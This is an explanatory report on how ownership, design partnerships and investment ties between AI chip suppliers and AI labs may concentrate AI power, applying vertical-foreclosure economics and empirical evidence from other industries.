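# How ties between AI chip designers and AI labs affect the concentration of AI power

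## Who designs, makes and buys AI chips

Artificial intelligence (AI) models such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of AI quickly. Most of this arithmetic is multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). AI labs, the organisations that train the most capable ("frontier") models, need enough accelerators to keep up with rivals in both training, in which a model learns from data, and inference, in which the finished model answers users.

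Many labs buy or rent their accelerators from companies that have little part in building models, but some AI developers also design their own. Google has done so for more than a decade, and OpenAI unveiled an accelerator in June 2026. Chip suppliers have also taken shares in labs that buy from them. These ties may affect how many companies can build frontier AI, and how much control suppliers or governments have over those companies.

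### From architecture to data centre

No company makes an accelerator from start to finish. OpenAI's Jalapeño, an inference chip, is an example of how firms divide the work.

Chip design starts with the architecture, which sets how much arithmetic the chip can do at once, how much memory it has, and how data travel between the two. OpenAI (2026) described Jalapeño as designed from scratch for large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. Nvidia leads the industry at this stage. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) lists AMD and Broadcom as the other large American designers, and includes Broadcom because it designs chips jointly with big data-centre operators such as Google.

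Before a factory can make a chip, engineers have to turn its architecture into a physical layout of transistors and wires, check the layout against the factory's rules, and hand over the final files, which is called tape-out. A firm that does this work for a customer and arranges the supply is called a design partner. OpenAI uses Broadcom, which also supplies the networking chips that connect one Jalapeño to the next. Broadcom has long been a design partner for Google's TPUs too, and Google now also uses Taiwan's MediaTek, as Liu reported in *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* (2026). So OpenAI and Google share a supplier while competing over models.

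The layout then goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other firms. OpenAI did not name Jalapeño's foundry when it unveiled the chip, but designers of such advanced chips have few foundries to choose from. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) has the vast majority of the world's capacity for the two most advanced generations of chips in wide use, according to *AI Chip Components*, a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI. Samsung also makes leading-edge chips, and Intel is trying to win more outside customers, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The foundries depend on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest patterns.

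An accelerator also needs memory that can supply data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. This is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of several memory chips placed right beside the processor. Jalapeño has 216 gigabytes of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Only three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

The last relevant manufacturing step is packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one working part. Today's leading accelerators usually use a TSMC process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). It places the processor and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them.

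Celestica, a manufacturing company, builds the boards and racks for Jalapeño. The racks go into data centres that OpenAI plans with Microsoft and other partners, where OpenAI runs its models. Designing its own chip may make OpenAI less dependent on Nvidia, but it still depends on the small group of firms that make advanced chips and memory for nearly everyone.

That group's capacity is tighter at some stages, and in some years, than in others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) together used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its CoWoS capacity, and the shortage moved to memory. By the same estimates, the four companies took nearly all of the world's HBM in the second half of 2025. Some large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production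 lines at SK Hynix. The processors themselves were easier to get. AI accounted for only about 11% of leading-edge wafers (the silicon discs on which foundries print chips) in 2024 and 2025, so AI chip designers could get more by outbidding makers of phones and PCs. Epoch AI expects this to get harder as newer accelerators move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

A shortage can hurt a buyer by raising prices or by cutting off supply. To tell which matters more, the economist Piyush Akimitsu uses a standard result from cost theory in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the price of an input rises by 1%, the cost of the product rises by 1% times that input's share of the cost. HBM made up about two-thirds of the component cost of the four designers' accelerators by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a 10% rise in its price would add almost 7% to component costs. Gallium, a metal produced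 almost entirely in China, is such a small part of a chip's cost that its price hardly matters, but a chipmaker that needs gallium and cannot get it cannot make its chips.

### Merchant, custom and captive chips

A merchant chip is one that its designer sells on the open market, as Nvidia does with its GPUs. A custom chip is designed for the workloads of a single company or a few named customers. A captive chip is one that its designer keeps for its own use.

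"Custom" describes whom a chip is designed for and "captive" describes who may use it, though people often use the words interchangeably. Google's TPUs are custom but not captive. Google designs them around its own Gemini models but also offers them through its cloud business to outside customers, such as the trading firm Citadel Securities. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, describes this policy as "Co-designed for Gemini, open for everyone". OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is harder to classify because the company built it to run any large language model but has presented it as part of its own infrastructure.

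A captive chip gives its owner more computing power and may free some merchant chips for other buyers, but it does not give any other lab a new supplier. Other labs gain a new supplier when they can rent a custom chip, although they then depend on a company that may also compete with them.

### How labs and chip designers tie themselves together

The tightest tie is common ownership. Google's parent company owns a chip design team, a cloud business and Google DeepMind, the lab that develops Gemini. According to Vahdat, Google designed its latest TPUs in partnership with DeepMind. Its engineers sized the fast memory on the inference chip to fit the working notes that a reasoning model keeps while it produces an answer. They also designed the data centres together with the chips. Inside one company, chip designers and model builders can plan years ahead without a contract between them. Google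 still needs contracts with suppliers. Broadcom's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to American investors, describes a long-term agreement to develop and supply future TPUs, and a separate agreement to supply parts for Google's AI racks that could run through 2031.

A lab without a chip business can design its own accelerator and hire a partner to help. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would design accelerators and that Broadcom would help develop them and deploy racks of them by the end of 2029. The planned total is 10 gigawatts, measured by the electricity the project would draw. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The lab decides what the chip is good at, but it relies on its partner to get the chip made. Anthropic is moving in the same direction. It confirmed in August 2026 that it was hiring engineers to design custom chips, according to The Standard's *Anthropic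 to build in house chip design team for Claude hire engineers* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude* reports that Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, its existing suppliers, remain central to its plans.

In a looser arrangement, the supplier owns the chip and develops it with a main customer. Amazon develops its Trainium accelerators through its subsidiary Annapurna Labs, with help from outside design partners such as Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic is Trainium's most important outside customer and works with Annapurna's engineers on the chips. It can ask for features that suit its models, but Amazon owns the design and decides who else may use it.

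In engineering terms, the loosest tie is financial. Nvidia sells standard GPUs to many buyers and has invested in labs that buy them, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A supplier can also lend to a lab. Neither arrangement requires changes to the chip, and competing labs can buy the same one. The lab gets more money to spend on accelerators, and the supplier gains if the lab does well.

These forms are ordered from tightest to loosest by how closely the two sides work on the chip, not by influence. A supplier that holds a large stake in a lab, or is owed a large debt by it, could have more say over the lab's decisions than one that only shares its engineering plans. A lab can also have more than one form of tie. Besides its work with Amazon, Anthropic has agreed to use about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity through Broadcom from 2027, though how much it ends up using depends on its "continued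 commercial success".

### What "concentration of AI power" means

Concentration means that a few organisations hold most of something. Power is harder to define. The political economist Susan Strange distinguished the power to win a particular dispute from structural power, the power to shape the framework in which everyone else has to act. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) applies this idea to AI and treats control of infrastructure and finance as structural power. A company that decides which AI chips exist and who gets them first has structural power even if it never tells a lab what to do.

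*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, makes a similar argument about the largest technology companies. Their control of computing, cloud services and models can support innovation and spread useful tools, but it can also create dependencies that smaller firms and governments struggle to escape. According to the study, power is most troubling when the people it affects cannot negotiate, change providers or get a decision reviewed. Both accounts are persuasive as descriptions but too broad to test. Three narrower parts are easier to measure.

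One aspect of AI power is who can train and run frontier models. Analysts can count the labs that do so and estimate how the world's computing power is divided among them. To add up different chips, they often use H100-equivalents, which express a chip's computing power as a number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used GPU. A related question is whether ties between chip designers and AI labs make it harder for new labs and chip designers to get started, or bring in chips and money that would not otherwise exist.

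Power over AI also depends on who can set terms for others. Useful evidence includes whether a lab has a second source (an independent supplier that can deliver the same or an equivalent chip), how much it would cost to switch, and what the lab's contracts require. A minimum commitment, for instance, obliges a buyer to pay an agreed sum whether or not it uses the capacity. This evidence helps show whether a tie leaves a lab relying on a single supplier or gives it a way to stop relying on Nvidia.

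The remaining part is who can resist or steer governments. Akimitsu draws on work by the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a company both the means and the motive to seek political power, which can then protect its market. Researchers can look for this in the exemptions companies win and the rules they change. Concentration can also help governments, because officials can more easily stop certain chips from reaching a foreign buyer when there are two suppliers than when there are twenty. The question of governability is whether the ties make it easier or harder for governments to control AI through its hardware.

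Governments are customers as well as regulators. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) ranks organisations by who supplies whom. Chip and infrastructure suppliers such as TSMC and Broadcom are near the top, and the American and Indian governments are near the bottom, among the buyers. The data come from public sources and from a search that started with model developers, so the ranking is incomplete and somewhat skewed. It also leaves out the power to ban a sale, which only governments have.

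Power can spread among AI labs while becoming more concentrated among the companies that make and supply their chips. For example, a new custom chip might let one more lab train frontier models. If TSMC made the chip and Broadcom supplied it, the lab's money would also strengthen two companies that already hold strong positions.

### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). It is the sum of the squares of every firm's market share in per cent:

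HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the share of the first firm, s₂ that of the second, and so on for all n firms. Two made-up markets show how it works:

Four suppliers with 25% each: 25² + 25² + 25² + 25² = 2,500  
One supplier with 70% and three with 10% each: 70² + 10² + 10² + 10² = 5,200

Both markets have four suppliers, but squaring the market shares gives a large supplier much more weight. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is four in the first market and slightly under two in the second. American competition agencies treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu calculates an HHI of 1,410 for cloud computing, which is below that threshold, and 8,100 for advanced packaging, because TSMC does about 90% of it.

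The HHI depends heavily on which chips the analyst counts as part of the market. Suppose the second made-up market covers 100 merchant chips, and another company makes 100 captive chips for itself. If the analyst counts those too, the shares become 50%, 35%, 5%, 5% and 5%, and the HHI drops from 5,200 to 3,800, even though no lab has gained a new place to buy chips. The HHI is also calculated as if every firm were independent. If the largest supplier bought a fifth of a lab's shares and signed it to a five-year contract, the HHI for chips would stay the same until the lab's purchases changed.

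## Economic theory on withholding chips from rival labs

A company that owns both a chip business and an AI lab helps a competitor each time it sells accelerators to another lab. It could refuse to sell, or sell only on worse terms. Economists call both input foreclosure, and they disagree about how often it would be profitable. Riordan (2005) traces the disagreement over several decades. Early writers feared that a monopolist could extend its power from one market into another. In the 1960s and 1970s, Chicago School economists replied that this fear had weak foundations and that vertical integration, in which one firm controls successive stages of production, makes companies more efficient. Later economists used game theory to work out when integration does harm competitors and customers.

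A small example illustrates most of the argument. Each unit of an AI service needs one chip, which costs $20 to make, and there are no other costs. At a price of P dollars, customers buy Q = 100 − P units.

### Why a single owner may charge less

Suppose one chip supplier sells to one lab, and the two have separate owners and no competitors. If the lab pays w for each chip and charges customers P, its profit is (P − w)(100 − P). This is highest when P is halfway between w and 100, so the lab buys (100 − w)/2 chips. The supplier anticipates this when it sets w. Each chip costs it $20, so its profit is (w − 20)(100 − w)/2, which is highest at w = 60. The lab therefore pays $60 for each chip, charges customers $80 and sells 20 units. The supplier earns $800 and the lab earns $400, for a total of $1,200.

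If one company owns both the supplier and the lab, the chip costs it only $20. Its best price is $60, at which it sells 40 units and earns $1,600. Customers pay less and the owner earns more than the two separate firms combined, because separate firms each add their own profit margin, a problem known as double marginalisation. If a separate lab cut its price, it would buy more chips and the supplier would earn more, but the lab has no reason to consider the supplier's profit.

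Two firms can sometimes avoid double marginalisation without merging. The supplier could sell chips at their cost of $20 and charge the lab a fixed fee. The lab would then choose the $60 price by itself, and any fee between $800 and $1,200 would leave both firms better off than before. Competition between labs also reduces the problem by shrinking their margins. So double marginalisation is a good argument for integration only where contracts are crude and labs face little competition.

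Integration can also hurt the lab itself. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyses a merger one step further down the supply chain, between a company that develops a model and a company that builds it into products. After the merger, the second company pays no licence fee, so it puts more effort into adapting the model and gains experience it can use later. In the main version of the paper's analysis, however, it can no longer switch to a newcomer's model, even one that would be cheaper to adapt. Similarly, a lab inside a chip company gets chips at cost but may have to keep using them when another company's are better.

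### The one-profit argument

The Chicago School's best-known argument uses the same numbers but assumes many labs, which compete until their profit margins disappear. Customers then pay what the labs pay for the chip. A supplier with no competitors charges $60 for the chip, sells 40 and earns $1,600, the same as the integrated company earned. Buying a lab would not increase the supplier's profit. If the supplier bought all the labs and raised the price to $70, it would sell 30 units and earn $1,500.

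In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, the law professor Barnett (2026) explains that there is only one monopoly profit to take from a chain of production, so a monopolist who integrates probably does so to lower costs. He also describes how this reasoning has influenced American courts. He accepts an exception that many economists and courts recognise, which is that integration can force a newcomer to enter two markets at once. If every chip supplier kept its chips for its own lab, a new lab would need a chip business, and if every lab bought only from its owner, a new chip designer would need a lab.

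The one-profit argument depends on the strong assumptions that the supplier has no competitors and can set its monopoly price and stick to it. It also covers only prices and profits. In the example, these are the same whether or not the supplier owns the labs, but an owner also decides who may use the chips and for what. That control matters for the concentration of power even if customers pay no more.

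### When a monopolist cannot keep its promises

*Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (Hart and Tirole, 1990) found a gap in the argument. A monopolist selling to several competing buyers may be unable to collect its full profit, because it has a reason to undercut its own customers.

Suppose the supplier in the example sells to two competing labs. It would like to sell each lab 20 chips for a lump sum of $1,200, which is what a lab earns from 20 units at a price of $60. But once Lab A has agreed, the supplier can secretly offer Lab B ten more chips. Customers then buy 50 units at $50. Lab B's revenue rises by $300 and the extra chips cost $200 to make, so the supplier and Lab B have $100 to share. Lab A's revenue falls to $1,000, which is less than it paid. A sensible Lab A would expect this and refuse to pay $1,200. If both labs expect the supplier to make whatever private deal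 suits it best with the other, each ends up with about 27 chips. Customers pay about $47, and the three companies together earn about $1,422.

Buying Lab A solves the supplier's problem. Every chip the supplier sells to Lab B now lowers the price its own lab can charge, so it stops selling to Lab B. The price rises back to $60 and the profit to $1,600.

| Arrangement | Price to customers | Units sold | Total profit |
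|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier and one lab, separate owners | $80 | 20 | $1,200 |
| One supplier and one lab, same owner | $60 | 40 | $1,600 |
| One supplier selling secretly to two competing labs | about $47 | about 53 | about $1,422 |
| One supplier that owns one lab and refuses the other | $60 | 40 | $1,600 |

Customers pay $60 after either merger in the table, down from $80 in the first case and up from $47 in the second. In theory, then, whether integration is harmful depends on how hard the labs were competing before it and on what kind of contracts they had.

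A supplier might try to get the same result by promising Lab A exclusivity. Hart and Tirole argue that such a promise may not hold because the buyer cannot easily check what the supplier ships to others, a third party may resell the goods, and courts have been hostile to some exclusive contracts. Resale is a problem for merchant chips, since a cloud company that buys them can rent them to any lab.

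Ordover, Saloner and Salop (1990) give a similar warning in *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure*, using a model with more than one supplier. When one supplier merges with a lab and stops selling to that lab's rival, the rival has to rely on the remaining supplier, which now faces less competition and can charge more. The merged company gains because its rival's costs have gone up, even though the other supplier collects the higher price.

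The model's weak point is the merged company's promise to stay out of the market. Once the remaining supplier raises its price, the merged company could profit by slightly undercutting it. Choi and Yi (1996), in *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure with Investment*, note that the result breaks down if the merged company cannot commit to its price. In the chip industry, keeping a chip captive might work as a commitment. A designer that has never sold its chip has no sales staff, customer support or software for customers, so it cannot quickly start selling when prices rise.

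### When refusing a rival pays

For a single chip, the decision comes down to a comparison of two sums. A supplier that refuses a rival lab loses the profit on the chip. In return, some of the customers whom the rival would have served with that chip come to the supplier's own lab. The supplier gains by refusing if

d × m > π

where π is the profit on the chip, d is the share of those customers who move to the supplier's lab, and m is what the supplier would earn by serving all of them, after every cost including the chips it needs. The break-even share is π/m.

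Suppose a supplier makes $15,000 by selling a chip to a rival lab, and serving all of the rival's customers itself would bring it $40,000. Refusing to sell is profitable if more than 37.5% of those customers (15,000/40,000) switch to the supplier. If half switch, the supplier gains $20,000 and loses $15,000. If a quarter switch, it gains only $10,000, so it should sell the chip.

A supplier's incentive to withhold chips depends heavily on the number of other labs. Suppose there are five equally attractive labs, including the supplier's own. If the supplier refuses to sell to one rival, the customers who leave that rival will spread evenly over the remaining four labs. The supplier's lab gets only about a quarter of them, which is too few, and the other three labs get most of the benefit at no cost to themselves. If the supplier instead refuses all four rivals and they have nowhere else to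 buy, nearly all their customers must come to the supplier or go without, and the supplier's share could be far above 37.5%. A supplier may therefore have a reason to cut off every rival at once even if it has no reason to cut off just one, but it would need to control almost all the chips to do so.

The incentive to withhold chips also depends on whether the industry's profit comes from chips or AI services. A supplier with high margins on chips gives up a lot of profit by refusing to sell them, and the owner of a lab that loses money gains little from extra customers. Barnett describes OpenAI as having exceptionally high costs and still losing money. On current profits alone, a dominant chip supplier might do better to sell to everyone. But m should include the profits that customers will bring in later years, so a supplier that expects AI services to become very profitable could decide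 to withhold chips.

The condition also applies to the looser ties that are common in AI. Hart and Tirole treat a merger as a way for two firms to share their profits, so a shareholding can be seen as a weaker form of merger. A supplier that owns 10% of a lab gets only 10% of the lab's gains. In the example, that is at most $4,000, even if every customer switches to that lab, while the supplier loses $15,000 in chip profit. Refusing to supply the rival could be profitable only if the supplier owned more than 37.5% of the lab. If the supplier also owns shares in the rival, as Nvidia would with some of its customers, those shares lose value too. Minority stakes alone are therefore a weak reason to cut off a rival, at least while the supplier has enough chips to sell to everyone.

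### A second source weakens the incentive

So far the rival has had nowhere else to buy. If it can replace a share r of the missing chips from another supplier, it keeps that share of its customers, and the condition becomes

d × (1 − r) × m > π

A supplier that refuses to sell chips to a rival lab loses the profit on them whether or not the rival can replace them. With the same dollar figures, if the rival can replace half of its chips, the share of its lost customers who must move to the supplier's lab for the refusal to break even rises from 37.5% to 75%. If the rival can replace more than 62.5% of its chips, refusing is unprofitable even if every lost customer moves to the supplier's lab.

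Hart and Tirole show that when another supplier can make an equivalent chip at a higher cost, a merged company still sells to the rival lab, at a price just below what the other supplier would charge, because the rival would otherwise buy elsewhere. The harm is then limited by how much more the other supplier's chip costs to make. In the first example, if a second supplier could make the chip for $40 rather than $20, the rival lab would get about 13 chips, instead of about 27 before the merger. Customers would pay about $53, which is more than the $47 they paid before the merger but less than the $60 they would pay if the rival got no chips. If the second supplier could match the $20 cost, the merger would not raise the price.

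A second chip supplier protects a lab only if the lab has software that runs on that supplier's chips and the supplier has spare capacity.

### A shortage strengthens it

The condition above assumes that refusing a sale means losing the chip profit. This is true when the supplier can make as many chips as it likes. When the number of chips is fixed, the supplier can sell the same chip to somebody else, and it loses only the difference between the two profits:

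d × m > π − π′

Here π′ is the profit on the sale to the other buyer. If that buyer pays $2,000 less than the rival lab would have paid, the break-even share falls from 37.5% to 5%. If it pays the same, the supplier gains if even one customer moves. A bank or a weather service would be a safer buyer than a competing lab, because the customers might move to the competing lab.

The supplier can also put the chip in its own data centre. Hart and Tirole call this situation "scarce supplies", in which a supplier with limited capacity merges with a buyer and sends its goods to that buyer. The lab left outside loses profit and may close. If it does, the other chip supplier loses a customer and may cut its own investment. Larger suppliers have a greater incentive to merge.

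Shortages also make second sources less useful, because other chip designers may have no extra chips to sell when packaging or memory runs short. In the condition, r and the cost of refusing then fall together. Theory therefore gives the most reason to worry about rival labs' access to chips during shortages like those of recent years.

A supplier that favours its own lab may not be trying to hurt anyone. If its lab has customers waiting and can earn $40,000 with a chip, the supplier makes more by using the chip there than by selling it for a $15,000 profit, even if no customer leaves the rival. An outsider would see the rival get fewer chips whatever the supplier's motive. To identify the motive, the outsider would need to know whether the supplier's lab had good uses for the extra chips, or whether the supplier passed over higher bids from rivals.

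A refusal can also bring in new competitors. In Hart and Tirole's model, a supplier that stands to lose a customer may rescue it by merging with it and paying part of its investment costs. They call this bandwagoning, and it can also lead firms to merge early to get ahead of others. One tie between a chip designer and a lab could therefore lead to more. Every existing lab might then have a backer, which would keep more labs open than a series of closures would, but a new lab without a backer would find it harder to start.

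### Worse terms and late delivery

Refusing to sell chips to rival labs is the crudest way to withhold them and the easiest for a regulator to spot. Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in the 1980s that a supplier can profit by raising its rivals' costs while still selling to them. An independent supplier sets its price at the point where a small increase would gain it about as much as it loses. A supplier that also owns a lab gains more from the same increase, because some of the rival's customers will switch to its lab. It therefore wants to charge rivals at least a little more than an independent supplier would. Integration can also lower prices, because the supplier's own lab gets chips at cost, which avoids double marginalisation (one markup by the chip supplier and another by the lab).

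Delaying a rival's chips may cost the supplier less than refusing to sell them. If the supplier ships a chip six months late and the rival waits for it, the supplier still makes its $15,000 but loses $600 in interest, at 8% a year. If the $40,000 of service profit comes in evenly over four years, six months of it is worth $5,000. The break-even share is then 600/5,000, or 12%, less than a third of the figure for an outright refusal. The supplier could also give the rival less engineering help, or let its own lab have each new generation of chips first.

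Delaying chip deliveries to a rival lab carries risks for the supplier, which limit its use as a tactic. A lab that keeps receiving its chips late will look harder for another supplier, and other customers may start to worry that they will be next. But deliberate delays are difficult to prove, because many deliveries are late in a shortage and a supplier can truthfully blame its factories for some of them.

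### When a rival chip designer runs out of customers

Ties can also harm chip designers through customer foreclosure, in which so many buyers are tied to existing suppliers that a new supplier cannot sell enough to cover its costs. Suppose a new accelerator costs $500 million to design and its designer earns $5,000 on each one. The designer must sell 100,000 to break even. If labs buy 400,000 accelerators but have promised 80% of their purchases to other suppliers, only 80,000 are left. The new designer would lose money even if its chip were better and it won every remaining order. Shared ownership and long contracts have the same effect while they last.

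Hart and Tirole also describe a version of this, which they call "scarce needs". A supplier merges with a buyer to make sure the buyer buys only from it. If the other supplier is just as efficient and stays in business, the merger moves profit from one company to another but does not raise prices. The danger is that the other supplier leaves the market, making the merged company the only supplier, with no reason to sell to its lab's rivals.

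They expect this motive when suppliers have spare capacity or buyers are in a slump, and the scarce-supplies motive in the opposite conditions. The same tie can therefore pose different risks as the market changes. While accelerators are scarce, a new chip designer can probably find buyers, and the labs without ties to a designer are the ones at risk. If the building boom ends, labs will have plenty of chips to choose from, and designers without a tied customer will struggle.

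Hart and Tirole suggest looking hardest at mergers involving firms that are large, unusually efficient, or have done a lot of business with outsiders. A merger between two companies that already traded mostly with each other takes little away from anyone else. On this view, a merger between Nvidia and a leading lab would be more worrying than Google's long-standing ownership of both TPUs and DeepMind, because far more labs depend on Nvidia. Their model also treats a rival's exit as having some benefit, because it saves investment that only served to take business from others. That may be sound as an account of costs and prices, but the exit also leaves fewer companies in control.

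### A formal model of AI services

Most of this theory is much older than modern AI. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, applies it to the present industry, although the scarce good he studies is access to an AI model, not a chip. One company sells access to its model to independent developers, who build applications with it, and the company also has its own application. It can give the developers slower or less reliable service than it gives itself, and Besanson asks when it would choose to.

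In his model, an application's quality depends partly on the service it gets from the model's owner and partly on the developer's own work. The owner first sets the access price and everyone's quality of service, and developers then decide whether to enter. Customers choose among the applications according to a standard demand formula, called logit, in which better or cheaper applications win larger shares. The developers are all alike. The owner gives them worse service than it gives itself if

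α × m × s₁ × [(1 − s₁) + s] > p × ρ × η / q

The left side is the owner's gain in its own application, where α is the share of quality that comes from its service, m is its profit margin, s₁ is its market share and s is each rival's share. The right side is the access revenue it would lose because fewer developers come or stay, where p is the access price, ρ is the chance that a developer enters, η is how strongly developers react to quality and q is the quality they get. This is the same comparison as in the withholding condition for chips, with access revenue in place of chip profit. The owner is more likely to treat developers worse when its own application is very profitable, and less likely to when the access price is high or developers can easily leave.

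Besanson adds two extensions that would also make sense for chips. In the first, a form of hold-up, the owner of a model treats developers well until they have built their products around it, then gives them worse service once leaving is expensive. In the second, the owner keeps its most capable model for selected partners. A chip designer could do the same with its newest accelerator while selling the previous one to everybody. He thinks such an advantage lasts longer than an ordinary difference in speed, because competition in the older product does not erode it. He also acknowledges that there can be good safety reasons to restrict a powerful model.

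Besanson acknowledges that the model leaves out competition between owners, and notes that three large companies sold model access to businesses in April 2026. Software that lets a developer switch between models also weakens the incentive. Switching chips usually takes more work, so a chip supplier's customers may have less protection. However, a supplier cannot easily slow down chips that a lab has already bought, a protection that labs renting their chips lack.

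His model is useful for showing what would push a company to treat rivals worse, but his ranking of companies needs better evidence. He estimates how much worse each company's service to outsiders would be, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gets about 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. He set several inputs by judgment, and nobody had systematically measured the real differences in service. The Google figure also does not fit his own formula. In the model, the quality that the owner gives itself is α × m × s₁ × (1 − s₁), divided by a cost factor that he sets to 1. For Google he uses α = 0.8 and m = 0.4, and s₁ × (1 − s₁) can never exceed 0.25. Google's own quality is therefore at most 0.08, and the gap between Google and its rivals cannot be larger than that.

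### The argument that non-exclusive ties are mostly harmless

Barnett sees little danger in the same industry. He argues that partnerships between large technology companies and AI labs are a sensible division of labour, in which the companies supply money and computing power and the labs do the research. His main example is Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI at first agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud. In January 2025 the companies replaced this with a right of first refusal, which they dropped in October 2025. By then OpenAI had also signed with Oracle, CoreWeave and Google's cloud business. Microsoft had also invested in other model developers, including Mistral and Inflection. Barnett argues that if Microsoft had wanted to keep OpenAI's models or its cloud spending to itself, it had clearly failed.

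He also suggests that without the partnership, OpenAI might have remained little known, because training frontier models costs so much that ordinary venture investors might not have paid for it. A ban on such ties could leave AI development to the few companies that can pay for it themselves. This is a strong point about entry. Economic models of foreclosure mostly start with labs that already exist, so they can miss the benefit of a tie that creates a new lab.

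A non-exclusive contract lets the lab buy elsewhere, which helps against customer foreclosure, but it does not oblige the supplier to sell to the lab's rivals, so it does not prevent input foreclosure. Even without exclusivity, a large minimum commitment can use up a lab's budget and have much the same effect. Barnett's evidence is mainly about cloud providers, and a lab with contracts at three of them may be renting Nvidia chips from all three. He counts Google's and Amazon's chips as competition for Nvidia, which is fair only where outsiders can rent them.

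Microsoft's reasons for loosening its terms are unclear, but competition and OpenAI's need for more computing power are likely ones. Competition authorities in the United States and Britain had also begun to examine the partnership before January 2025. Besanson similarly credits both competitors and regulators for Microsoft's later decision to offer Anthropic's models in its office software. If he is right, the good behaviour that Barnett observed is partly a result of regulatory scrutiny that Barnett thinks unnecessary.

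### Evidence from other industries

Since theory allows both outcomes, economists have tried to find out which is more common. A 2007 survey by Francine Lafontaine and Margaret Slade, which lawyers and economists still cite, lists ten studies that tested for foreclosure or higher costs for rivals. Six found some sign of one or the other. Lafontaine and Slade still came out in favour of integration, because the savings were larger than the harm in the two studies that compared them, and a longer list of studies on prices, costs and quality found no clear case of harm to consumers. They concluded that competition authorities should have to prove that a particular tie is harmful.

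There is also evidence that separation can raise prices. Prices or costs at the pump went up after some American states barred oil companies from running their own petrol stations. When British brewers had to give up many of their pubs, beer became more expensive, which Slade attributed to double marginalisation. These cases resemble the first two rows of the table above, though each pub or station was a small local business, not a rival on the scale of an AI lab.

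Cement is a closer comparison because concrete producers cannot do without it and few companies make it. Hart and Tirole also used the industry as an example. An early study by Bruce Allen in 1971 reported foreclosure, but it was purely descriptive. Ali Hortaçsu and Chad Syverson later used much better data on ready-mixed concrete and found the opposite, with lower prices and higher output where cement makers owned more concrete plants. They attributed this to size, since the integrated companies ran larger concrete businesses, and large concrete businesses without a cement plant did just as well. Their result is reassuring about prices, but it does not show that owning the input supplier caused the improvement.

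Studies of petrol and cable television give more support to the foreclosure theories. Justine Hastings and Richard Gilbert found that an integrated refiner charged independent stations higher wholesale prices where it competed with them more, as the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts. Tasneem Chipty found that American cable companies that owned television channels carried fewer competing ones. The integrated companies were also more efficient, and her estimate of the overall effect on consumers was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

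*Evaluating the Evidence on Vertical Mergers* (Beck and Scott Morton, 2020) re-examined the studies behind the favourable surveys and found them much less conclusive. Of 31 studies, two had no statistical analysis and six relied on share prices or similar measures. A rival's shares would fall whether the merged company had become more efficient or had started to withhold supplies, so share prices cannot distinguish between the two. Eight other studies compared integrated and separate firms at one point in time, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. Among 17 newer studies, 11 found some harm and 9 found some benefit; some found both. Slade herself told a hearing at the US Federal Trade Commission in 2018 that the results were mixed and came from a narrow set of industries.

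Beck and Scott Morton also point out that researchers can study only the mergers that happened. If the authorities block the worst ones, or companies never propose them, the rest will look harmless. So mild effects under strict rules are weak evidence of what companies would do under lenient ones. This matters for AI because many ties are contracts and minority shareholdings that may never go through a merger review.

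*Integrating the Literature*, a later reassessment, ranks the studies by the strength of their methods and finds only neutral or beneficial effects among the strongest. It disagrees with Beck and Scott Morton partly over how to classify a study that finds some harm to rivals but a larger saving for consumers. One method counts such a study as evidence of harm, and the other counts it as evidence of benefit. The second method is better for judging effects on prices. But harm to rivals matters in itself for the concentration of AI power, because cheaper service does not bring back a lab that has closed.

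Most of these studies cover a single industry, but Boehm and Sonntag's *Vertical Integration and Foreclosure* uses records of buyers and sellers across many industries and countries. It finds that a supply relationship was more likely to end when the supplier merged with the buyer's competitor than when it merged with an unrelated company. The result also held for only those mergers that followed outside pressure on the supplier's share price, which makes it less likely that failing relationships caused the mergers. Of the evidence from other industries, this is the closest to the case of a lab whose chip supplier buys a rival lab. The study does not show who ended the relationship, though. The supplier may have cut off the buyer, or the buyer may have left to avoid sharing its plans with a competitor. Either way, the buyer needs another supplier, and there are very few suppliers of advanced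 accelerators.

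## Economic theory on how a custom chip binds a lab to its supplier

A lab can switch chip suppliers cheaply if its current chip and everything around it are standard, but not if it has helped design the chip, written software for it and built data centres to hold it. Much of that spending is worthless with any other chip, and economists call it relationship-specific investment. It exposes the lab to hold-up, in which one party worsens the terms after the other has spent money it cannot get back.

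### How hold-up works

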